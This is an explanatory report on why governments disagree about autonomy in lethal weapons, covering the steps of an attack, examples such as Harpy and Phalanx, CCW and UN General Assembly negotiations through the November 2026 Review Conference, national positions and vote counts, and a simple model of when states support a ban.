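# Why governments disagree about acceptable machine autonomy in military decisions

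## Machine autonomy in war and the forums where governments debate it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. The international debate over autonomous weapons began in 2013. By 2026, some governments wanted a treaty banning all of them, some wanted a treaty banning certain ones and regulating the rest, and others wanted no new treaty.

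All sides accept that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. Among other things, it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Governments disagree about how much of an attack people may hand to a machine while still meeting those duties, and about whether new binding rules are needed.

### The steps of an attack

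Suppose an enemy air-defence radar switches on behind the front. To destroy it, a force must find it by picking up its signal or spotting it on video. Someone must identify it as a hostile military radar and not, say, a civilian airport's weather radar. The force must track the radar, because such equipment moves. It must also select the radar, which means deciding that this object, out of everything in view, is the one to strike and that the strike is lawful. The force then engages (fires on) the radar, assesses the damage and decides whether to fire again.

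NATO doctrine has a similar sequence for targets that turn up unexpectedly, and a slower procedure for targets that planners know about in advance. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the slower procedure as a series of filters. NATO's governing council first decides which kinds of target the force may consider. Intelligence staff locate candidates and compile a file on each, and reviewers check the evidence and then the legality of a strike. Commanders rank the targets that pass. Before firing, the crew must confirm that it is aiming at the listed target.

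Target selection does not happen at a single moment, and "the machine selects the target" can mean several things. A bomb that flies to fixed coordinates selects nothing. Sari judges it unrealistic for now that a weapon could run the whole procedure alone, since a deployed weapon lacks the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. Governments argue about weapons between these two extremes, where people choose a category of target and the machine finds and attacks individual members of it.

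Four kinds of system show how the division of labour varies.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Loitering munition (Harpy) | Air-defence gun in automatic mode (Phalanx) | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, through the drone's sensors | Machine | Machine | Machine, from many data sources |
| Identify | Crew | Machine, using a library that people compiled | Machine, using criteria that people set | Machine proposes, analyst checks |
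| Track | Crew, with machine help | Machine | Machine | Often machine |
| Select | Crew and commander | People choose the category, machine the individual radar | People set the criteria, machine the individual missile | Machine may rank candidates, a person decides |
| Engage | Crew | Machine | Machine | A separate weapon, on a person's order |
| Assess | Crew | People, by other means | Machine | People, sometimes with software |

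A remotely piloted drone can automatically hold its course and keep its camera on an object the crew has marked. Lawyers have few concerns about this kind of automation. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL), proposed concentrating on "critical functions", chiefly selecting and attacking targets, both of which a drone's crew still controls.

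A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it has a target. Many models wait for an operator to choose the target on a screen, but Israel's Harpy does not. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a crew can launch it with no information about where any target is. The Harpy detects radar signals, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People have already classed those radars as lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but no person has looked at the particular radar that the weapon destroys.

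In automatic mode, the Phalanx performs more of the sequence, searching for missiles, tracking them, firing and checking whether they have been destroyed. It has drawn far less criticism than weapons that search for targets on land, probably because it mostly fires at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Governments disagree about whether it selects its targets. Britain argued in 2018 that such a gun detects objects that fit the controller's parameters but does not choose a target by its own reasoning.

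A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who takes the formal decision. The best-known examples are the US military's Maven and Israel's Lavender. Another Israeli system, Habsora, reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data before it alerts an analyst, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address. Most lawyers do not treat such software as an autonomous weapon because it applies no force. At least one human decision comes between its output and a strike, but Sari notes that in some uses the operator may only confirm what the software has proposed, and a person who only confirms may exercise less judgment than the engineers who chose Harpy's library. The legal category is therefore a poor measure of a machine's influence over who gets killed.

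### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses simpler terms based on the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (Creutz, 2026), gives the usual definitions. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each use of lethal force, on the loop when a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. A remotely piloted drone has a human in the loop. A Phalanx in automatic mode, with a sailor at the console, has a human on the loop. Harpy, which needs no confirmation before it dives, is the standard example of a weapon with the human out of the loop.

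These labels are useful but imprecise. The same weapon can move between categories when its settings change. A human on the loop can intervene only if there is time, and a missile closing on a ship leaves seconds. The labels also do not match the legal definitions. The US Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes weapons under human supervision, because the operator can intervene but does not have to. People who call a weapon autonomous only when the human is out of the loop mean a much smaller group.

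Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. Harpy matches signals against a list, and the Phalanx dates from the 1970s. Creutz gives a more extreme example, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, a system for launching a nuclear attack that relied on predefined sequences of actions. Machine learning makes it possible to automate attacks on targets that do not broadcast a radar signal. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, for example, can learn what a type of target looks like before a strike and then look for it with its own camera. Some of the military systems that use AI most heavily are decision-support systems, which are not weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore cover different equipment from a treaty on military AI.

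### Geneva, New York and the rolling text

The main forum for the dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols on particular weapons to the convention, and it has five so far, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. One protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had put them into general use, and campaigners often cite it as the model for regulating autonomous weapons.

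The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a single government can block a text by objecting. That gives states that oppose new rules a reason to keep the subject in Geneva, and in September 2026 Russia called discussing it elsewhere counterproductive. Supporters of a treaty also have a reason to stay, since the CCW includes the countries that build the weapons.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work and can make recommendations, but only the parties can make decisions. The group is open to every party, and observer states, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

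The other forum is the UN General Assembly in New York, where the First Committee handles disarmament. The committee debates draft resolutions, votes on them and recommends them to the full Assembly, which votes again. A majority is enough to pass a resolution, so no government has a veto. In December 2024 a resolution on autonomous weapons passed with 166 votes in favour; Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, although the Assembly can open treaty talks by majority, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

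The subject reached these forums through the UN Human Rights Council. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, reported to the council on "lethal autonomous robots" and urged countries to halt their development, testing and use until international discussions had started. Governments preferred to treat the matter as arms control, and later that year the CCW parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts. The *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, compiled by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records what followed. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and at the end of 2016 the parties created the GGE. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies in full and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. These mostly restate what governments already accepted, which probably explains why they passed. In 2021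 the group met for twenty days but could not agree on a substantive report.

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let governments for and against a treaty work on the same document. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, merged national proposals into a draft that delegates came to call the rolling text, which the group revised from session to session between 2024 and 2026.

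The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the caution that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". It would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. That phrase combines two competing terms, of which "human control" usually implies a stricter duty than "human judgment". The measures under this requirement include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. They also include provisions for switching weapons off and for preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human. Most of these measures apply to what people do before activation, which makes sense because autonomous weapons by definition can operate without people afterwards.

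Delegates also disagreed about which steps the definition should list. They dropped the word "identify" from the draft in May 2025, argued over it in September and restored it in December. At the September session, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) called this a significant breakthrough that still left key questions about the definition open. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the delegate from Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. In November the parties did not agree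 to negotiate a treaty and gave the GGE two more years, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

### What governments say, require and buy

Speeches and votes in these forums are the easiest evidence of a government's view to collect, but they can mislead because a government gives up little by speaking or voting. Under a consensus rule, a government can call for a strict treaty knowing that another will block it, or keep quiet and let others block it.

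Doctrine is a second record, made up of the directives, manuals and review procedures that set out what a country's own forces may do. Examples include the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems and the legal checks that states run on new weapons. Because officers have to follow it, doctrine is better evidence of intended practice than a speech in Geneva. However, much of it is secret, and a published rule may contain exceptions that only insiders understand.

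The third record is procurement, meaning what a government pays to develop and buy. According to a SIPRI briefing for the March 2026 GGE session, listed by UNODA, this is the stage when officials specify how people and machines will work together and carry out legal reviews. Purchases are expensive and hard to fake, but they show what a weapon can do, and a commander in war may choose settings that are more cautious or less cautious than the purchase suggests.

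China shows why the three need separate treatment. Its diplomats have said that they favour a binding treaty when "conditions are mature", and that any acceptable autonomous weapon must remain under human control. Creutz contrasts these statements with a robot dog carrying a machine gun, which China presented in 2024, and the Jiutian, a large drone built to release swarms of smaller ones, which first flew successfully in December 2025. The contrast suggests bad faith but does not prove it, because a person can steer an armed robot dog by remote control and a swarm can wait for orders. Proving that a government's actions contradict its statements would require knowing which steps of an attack its machines perform on their own.

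Researchers and diplomats have offered many reasons why governments differ, and most fall into five categories. The first is military power, since states that expect to lead in autonomous weapons have more to lose from a ban than states that expect to face them. Threats may matter more, because a country with a dangerous neighbour, too few soldiers or an enemy that jams its radio links has an urgent use for weapons that work alone. Arms industries could also push governments to accept more autonomy, since a state whose firms build and export these systems has jobs and sales to protect. Military culture may be a fourth reason, if armed forces differ in how readily they delegate decisions and carry those habits over to machines. The last is legal tradition. Some governments have made humanitarian treaties central to their foreign policy, while others regard the existing law of war as complete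 and distrust additions to it.

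## What governments say, how they vote and how they define the weapons

Governments' positions on autonomous weapons are more complicated than support for or opposition to a treaty. Some governments call for a ban but define the banned weapons so narrowly that none may exist. Others have voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons while arguing against binding rules.

The fullest collection of official views is the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), produced after the General Assembly asked him to invite governments to submit them. It summarises the replies and prints those that arrived by late May. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, put the number of states covered at 73. Stop Killer Robots (2024), a coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty, counted 49 replies from individual states. The higher figure probably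 includes states that only joined a collective text, such as Brazil, which appears through a communiqué of Ibero-American leaders.

### Three positions

Governments that hold the existing-law position think current IHL is enough without new binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel are the clearest cases. The United States argued in its reply that IHL does not prohibit a weapon that can select and engage a target, and that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new limits and would leave each state to judge its own weapons through legal reviews, according to the law scholars Perrin and Zamani in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025). Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but would let each government choose how. It would also allow an "upper-level control system" to intervene in place of a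 human operator, which could mean that one machine supervises another.

Supporters of this position also make a humanitarian argument. In its 2024 submission, Israel said such weapons may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity. Others cited greater precision, less risk to soldiers and fewer errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. If these claims hold in combat, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The claims are hard for outsiders to check because armed forces rarely publish data on how such weapons perform.

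Governments that take the two-tier position would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select people as targets in ways that violate human dignity. For all others it would require "meaningful human control". Operators would have to understand how the weapon works, assess the place where they plan to use it and, where necessary, limit its targets, range, operating time and number of attacks. The Netherlands is most worried about weapons that can change their own task or rules of engagement without human approval. Bulgaria, which wrote a joint proposal with France, Germany, Italy and three other states, would put weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command in a separate category.

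Governments that support the two-tier position disagree about which weapons to ban. In a weak version, the ban covers only weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Several governments pointed out in their replies that the law already forbids using such weapons, so a treaty of this kind would mostly restate it and come close to the existing-law position. A strong version would also ban weapons that IHL does not clearly forbid, such as one that finds and attacks soldiers by itself. According to the Lieber Institute article, the two-tier and existing-law camps would both prohibit some uses, but they differ over whether current law is adequate.

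A full ban would prohibit all autonomous weapons by treaty. Creutz attributes this position to African, Latin American and Caribbean states and to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. These states' own texts are usually milder. The Ibero-American communiqué calls for "prohibitions and regulations", which is two-tier language. The Caribbean Community used a similar formula in 2023, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. Cuba would ban "fully autonomous weapons" and regulate semi-autonomous ones, in which it includes drones. Kiribati, which Perrin and Zamani class as prohibitionist, proposed a ban on weapons that a person's presence or approach can trigger. That would still allow weapons that attack radars or missiles. "Full ban" therefore tends to mean a ban on weapons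 without human control, and how many weapons that covers depends on the definition.

Twelve governments show the range.

| State | Closest position | What the government has said | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law | The right level of human judgment varies with context | Opposes, prefers a voluntary text |
| Russia | Existing law | No grounds for new limits; each state should choose its own forms of control | Opposes |
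| Israel | Existing law | Current law is adequate and autonomy has operational advantages | Opposes |
| India | Existing law | A treaty would be "premature"; worries about a wider technology gap between states | Opposes for now |
| South Korea | Probably existing law | Hosted a 2024 summit on responsible military AI | Opposes |
| Turkey | Unclear | Weapons without meaningful human control are "undesirable" and conflict with IHL | No clear commitment |
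| China | Two-tier, with a very narrow ban | Blanket bans would undermine legitimate defence | Supports one in principle, once states agree on definitions |
| France | Two-tier | Ready to negotiate measures before settling the form of the instrument | Open |
| Germany | Two-tier | Rejects weapons that operate entirely without human control | Supports an international prohibition |
| Pakistan | Two-tier | There is "a clear case" for a legal instrument | Supports |
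| Austria | Two-tier, with a broad ban | Wanted negotiations finished by 2026 | Supports, and sponsors the UN resolutions |
| Brazil | Two-tier | Called with other Ibero-American states for urgent negotiations | Supports |

*The Political Landscape* reports South Korea's opposition to a treaty and the view Turkey gave in a 2022 speech. The UN printed no reply from Turkey.

Several pairs of countries in the table are hard to fit to any simple explanation. India and Pakistan have fought each other repeatedly and both have nuclear weapons, yet Pakistan wants a treaty and India calls one premature. France and Germany have large arms industries but accept a partial ban. Israel and South Korea, which Creutz describes as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, do not accept one. China and the United States compete for the same military lead, but only China says it wants a treaty. The difference between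 their positions is smaller than this suggests because of how China defines the weapons it would ban.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a legal instrument could ban, and "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate according to its own situation. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts for radars, is a good test case for these criteria because it is one of the most autonomous weapons that armies own.

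- **Lethality.** The weapon must carry enough explosive to kill. Harpy does.
- **Autonomy.** There must be no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task". Nobody intervenes between Harpy's launch and its impact. But people compile its library of radar signals and decide where and when to launch it, and a government that counted this preparation as part of the task could say that Harpy lacks the feature.
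- **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it. Harpy probably has this feature, since its crew does not need to stay in contact with it. It gives up a dive if the radar goes silent, but then the enemy has ended the attack and not the crew. A radio link for recalling the weapon would remove the feature.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** The weapon must kill and maim whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets. Harpy does not do this, because it dives only on signals that match its library.
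- **Evolution.** The weapon must learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. Harpy compares signals with a fixed list and learns nothing.

China suggested a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The ban would not cover Harpy, which lacks at least two of them. Harpy does not fit easily into China's acceptable category either, because an acceptable weapon must always remain under human control and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A munition that works without an operator does not obviously meet either condition. Real weapons can therefore belong to neither category, and the proposal has no rule for them.

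China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five features, and few armed forces would want such a weapon. A commander has little use for a munition that kills regardless of the target, cannot be stopped and changes its behaviour in ways nobody expects, and IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Each feature added to the test narrows the ban, and a manufacturer can escape it by removing any one of them, for instance by fitting an off switch. A weapon fails Austria's test if it is either unpredictable or uncontrollable. China, which bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, could support its own proposed ban without giving up any of them.

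China's definition can also be read more charitably. China described its list as "not limited to" the five features and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It offered as a model the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is also narrow, covering only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A narrow definition may make a first agreement possible. In 2024 China also told the UN there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing IHL is adequate, a view the United States and Russia do not accept. However, the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* dates the five features to 2018, and China was still citing them in 2024. It had not moved towards the broader definitions that other governments preferred.

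The GGE's definition covers far more weapons. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the version the group adopted in September 2026 defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The combination must also be able to cause death. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time.

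Harpy appears to fall inside this definition, because its crew may not know where any radar is or when one will switch on. A cruise missile that a crew aims at a particular bridge falls outside. Harpy's inclusion is still open to argument, because the definition now requires more of the machine. A late-2024 draft covered weapons that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, so either of the first two steps was enough. The final text requires both identification and selection. A government could claim that the people who compiled Harpy's library had already identified the radars, and that the weapon only selects and attacks them.

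Governments also disagree about whether to keep the word "lethal". China insists on it, arguing that without it the talks would stray from the purpose of humanitarian arms control. Austria would drop it because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. Several governments also asked to exclude air-defence guns and missile-defence systems, arguing that these are defensive, follow predictable rules and have operated for decades without legal controversy.

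The GGE's text defines the weapons broadly but does not impose a broad ban. A force that launched Harpys over a sea lane for an hour could probably stay within the text's limits on targets, area and duration. The text also calls for a way to stop the weapon, but only where feasible, and the force might argue that it was not. Governments can accept either China's proposal or the GGE's text without giving up much, because China's ban covers only weapons that meet a definition few satisfy, and the GGE's more realistic definition comes with duties that mostly follow from existing law.

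Some delegations and observers thought the text grew weaker as the GGE sought consensus. Reaching Critical Will, a project that monitors disarmament meetings, reported in January 2026 that participants had noticed agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability missing from the draft. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs the project, quoted Belgium's warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC credited the draft with capturing areas of convergence. By November it was pointing out that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions or restrictions and had only reaffirmed general principles of IHL. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that behave unpredictably. The second ban had broad support but was not kept in the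 final text.

### Four years of votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full Assembly | 152 | 4 (Belarus, India, Mali, Russia) | 11, including China and Israel |
| 2024 | Full Assembly | 166 | 3 (Belarus, North Korea, Russia) | 15, including China, India, Iran and Israel |
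| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5, including Russia and the United States | 8 |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States) | 9, including China |

Vote totals from the committee and the full Assembly are not quite comparable because attendance differs. The texts also made different requests. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views, which required no concessions from any state. Its 2024 resolution welcomed the resulting report and noted calls for urgent progress based on a two-tier approach. The 2026 draft went further and called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. It still received 163 votes in favour, which is a better sign for treaty supporters than the similar totals of earlier years.

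A yes vote is still only weak evidence that a government supports a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can be binding or voluntary. *The Political Landscape* lists twelve states that opposed a binding treaty in 2025: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, Poland, both Koreas, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only five of them voted against the 2026 draft. The other seven must have abstained, missed the vote or voted in favour, though some may have changed their minds about a treaty by then.

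Individual governments have moved in both directions. India went from opposing the 2023 resolution to abstaining in 2024, while Israel went from abstaining to voting against. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but has voted against since the change of administration in Washington. China abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Abstaining fits its diplomacy well because it avoids both voting with Russia against a popular resolution and endorsing a discussion in a forum where it has no veto. China told the UN in 2024 that a hasty attempt to start over in other forums could undo the progress made in Geneva.

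### The Seventh Review Conference

Guterres had called for a treaty by the end of 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, was the last realistic chance to begin negotiating one that year. The GGE had just finished its work. Adoption of its final report was in doubt until the last day, when Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that diplomats feared the United States and Russia would block it. Nobody did, and the conference opened with an adopted text.

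Governments brought incompatible plans for what to do with it.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-state bloc | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Slower protocol plan in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
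| Mandate that the conference adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They accepted that disagreements remained but wanted negotiators to settle them while drafting a protocol, instead of repeating the same discussion. The Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument as a matter of urgency.

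In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments could revise a voluntary text more easily as technology and military practice change, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The mandate it proposed would have run for five years, with a report to the next review conference in 2031. The first two arguments are reasonable, but they do not address the fact that governments can abandon a voluntary text as quickly as they can apply it.

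Russia objected on both substance and procedure. According to Jurist, it maintained that existing IHL already governs these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, could not formally review how the convention was working, and dropped the opening part of its final declaration because states could not agree on it. The official record does not name the states responsible or give their reasons, so Russia's part in each failure is unclear.

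The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that the United States was among those opposed to such a mandate. The conference instead instructed the GGE to write an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", the same wording as in 2023, and did not use the word "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, to work out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and consider whether the law needs to develop further. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

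The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one. The GGE used to collect "elements" of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument, in two years instead of three. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity but said the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. 日本時事新聞 notes that the deadline comes from the slower protocol plan and the ten days a year from the American one, and that the mandate follows neither side's view on legal force.

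The decision on legal force will return in 2028 under the same rule. The GGE has to agree on its recommendation by consensus, so the United States or Russia can stop it from recommending a protocol, and Austria or Brazil can stop it from recommending a voluntary text. Unless one side changes its mind, the easiest outcome for the group will be to finish the document without a decision on its legal force.

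### Counting the supporters of a treaty

Campaigners and journalists often quote the number of states that want a treaty, and the figures vary widely. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, had counted 129 in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided by April 2025, according to *The Political Landscape*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. In November it counted 98 supporters of a treaty at the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. All three figures come from the same campaign, so political bias does not explain the differences between them.

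Part of the gap arises because the tracker covers 195 countries, while only 128 belong to the CCW. A state outside the convention can favour a treaty but has no say in Geneva. Of the 70-odd states ready to negotiate in August, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the membership.

The evidence that counts as support also differs. Trackers collect statements made over many years, often by groups of governments. In 2018 the African Group called for urgent negotiations on behalf of its 54 states, and in 2019 Indonesia spoke for the 125 members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Group statements are a poor guide to each member's views. India, Belarus and North Korea belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called for a binding instrument, but *The Political Landscape* lists all three as opponents of one. Researchers can correct for a member that publicly contradicts its bloc, but they can do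 little about one that has never spoken for itself and may not have thought hard about the question.

The November count should be the better guide to current support among CCW members because it recorded what governments said that week, when a mandate to negotiate was under consideration. But as *Jurist* describes it, the count includes states that were only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

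Support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for talks on an instrument of some kind. In November, 98 supported or were open to a binding instrument, and in August over 70 had been ready to start from a particular text. The groups and dates do not match exactly, so the decline is only a rough guide, but it is plausible that fewer states would back a more specific commitment. This also helps to explain how a joint working paper in November 2025 could carry the names of 44 states as different as Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which submitted it, and France, Germany and Pakistan, which signed on.

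The consensus rule inflates these numbers further. Suppose a government is privately unsure about a treaty but wants its voters and allies to give it credit for supporting one. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that the United States or Russia will block negotiations, it sees only a one-in-twenty risk that its support will lead to them. Even if a protocol followed, the government could decline to join, so it risks almost nothing by speaking in favour of a treaty.

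Other opponents can also stay silent, since a state gains nothing by objecting once Washington or Moscow has done so. The record of the November conference does not name the objectors, so even a state that did object may go unnoticed. Resistance to binding rules is therefore probably greater than the five votes against the 2026 resolution suggest, and fewer governments would probably accept such rules than the 98 that supported it.

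The United States and Russia may have allowed the GGE's report and the new mandate to pass because a complete collapse in Geneva would have strengthened the case for moving the talks to the General Assembly, where neither has a veto. They apparently preferred two more years of drafting under the consensus rule, which lets either of them block an agreement.

China and Japan both defend the consensus rule. China's *Working paper* (2025) describes the CCW's role as "irreplaceable", and China had earlier told the UN that consensus must govern matters of international security. Japan said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding provisions, and that such rules needed the participation of all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. Japan has good reason to avoid a treaty that would bind it but not its neighbours Russia and North Korea. But both governments'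 reasons are hard to judge from outside, because a government that wanted no rules at all would also insist on consensus and give the same reasons.

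## Military power and national status

Governments that expect to build better autonomous weapons than their rivals have a reason to oppose limits on them, while governments that cannot build them give up nothing by supporting a ban and may gain some protection. The five votes against the 2026 resolution broadly fit this explanation. The United States, Russia and Israel all develop such weapons, and Belarus and North Korea are Russian allies that probably followed Russia's lead. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report on the November conference, likewise attributes Russia's resistance to its wish, shared by the United States, for "a freer hand" to develop the weapons.

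Powerful states have rivals, and a ban on a weapon would restrict those rivals too. Whether a government opposes a ban should therefore depend on what it expects to gain from the weapon, how much it fears others having it, and whether it thinks a ban would work.

### When a ban is worth supporting

A simple rule makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, it uses invented numbers, and no government is known to decide this way. Take a state that would itself obey a ban, and give it four quantities:

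- a is its own gain from having the weapons.
- h is the harm it suffers if its rivals have them.
- p is the share of that harm that the ban would remove, from 0 to 1.
- r is the value it places on the norm, for example because its leaders think it wrong to let machines kill, or because they want credit for forbidding it.

Without a ban, the state gains a and suffers h, so its position is worth a − h. With a ban, it gives up a, gains r, and still suffers the part of the harm that the ban fails to remove, so its position is worth r − (1 − p) × h. The state is better off with a ban when p × h + r is greater than a, which is the support condition.

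| Case | a | h | p | r | p × h + r | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power, leaky ban | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | Opposes |
| Small state, leaky ban | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Supports |
| Great power, effective ban | 10 | 12 | 0.9 | 1 | 11.8 | Supports |

In this example, the great power's position without a ban is −2, because its own weapons benefit it by 10 and its rivals' weapons harm it by 12. A leaky ban lowers this to −5, because the great power loses all its own weapons while its rivals keep half their ability to hurt it. Under an effective ban the figure is −0.2. The great power therefore prefers an effective ban to no ban, and no ban to a leaky one. Its view of a ban changes when p rises above 0.75.

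The small state values the norm as much as what it would give up, so it would support any ban that reduces harm even slightly. Such a state can call for a treaty before anyone has worked out how to enforce it, but a great power would risk too much by doing so.

Great powers have good reasons to doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack may look exactly like one that does not, and a software change can turn the first into the second. A ban would also prevent little harm if the most dangerous rivals did not join, or if they replaced the banned weapons with others that did as much damage.

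The rule leaves out secret cheating, among other things that matter in practice. Suppose the great power facing a leaky ban expected to keep half its gain through a hidden programme. It would then give up 5 by joining instead of 10, and because 7 is more than 5, it would support the ban. A great power could therefore publicly support a ban whether it planned to obey it or evade it. Rivals who suspect evasion will lower their own estimates of p.

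Governments also bargain over several issues at once. The same great power is 3 points short of accepting the leaky ban, and sanctions relief or a trade agreement might make up the difference. A country that hardly cares about autonomous weapons might hold up talks on them to win a concession on another issue.

The quantities can also change. A leading power that expects its rivals to catch up within ten years may value a ban more than its present lead suggests. A single figure for *a* also combines a ship's defensive gun with a drone that hunts soldiers, although a government might refuse to give up the gun but welcome a ban on the drone.

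### The rivalry between the United States and China

In August 2020 an AI pilot beat a US Air Force pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The following summer, reports described a similar Chinese experiment with the same result. Simulations are far more predictable than real flight, but both armed forces could see what an opponent might gain by removing human reaction time from a fight. If one side speeds up its decisions, the other has to do the same or accept being slower.

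Creutz links American reluctance to accept limits to this competition, and reports that some experts believe China is developing autonomous weapons four or five times faster than the United States. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, which depends heavily on which weapons one counts, but it could still influence policy if American officials believe it.

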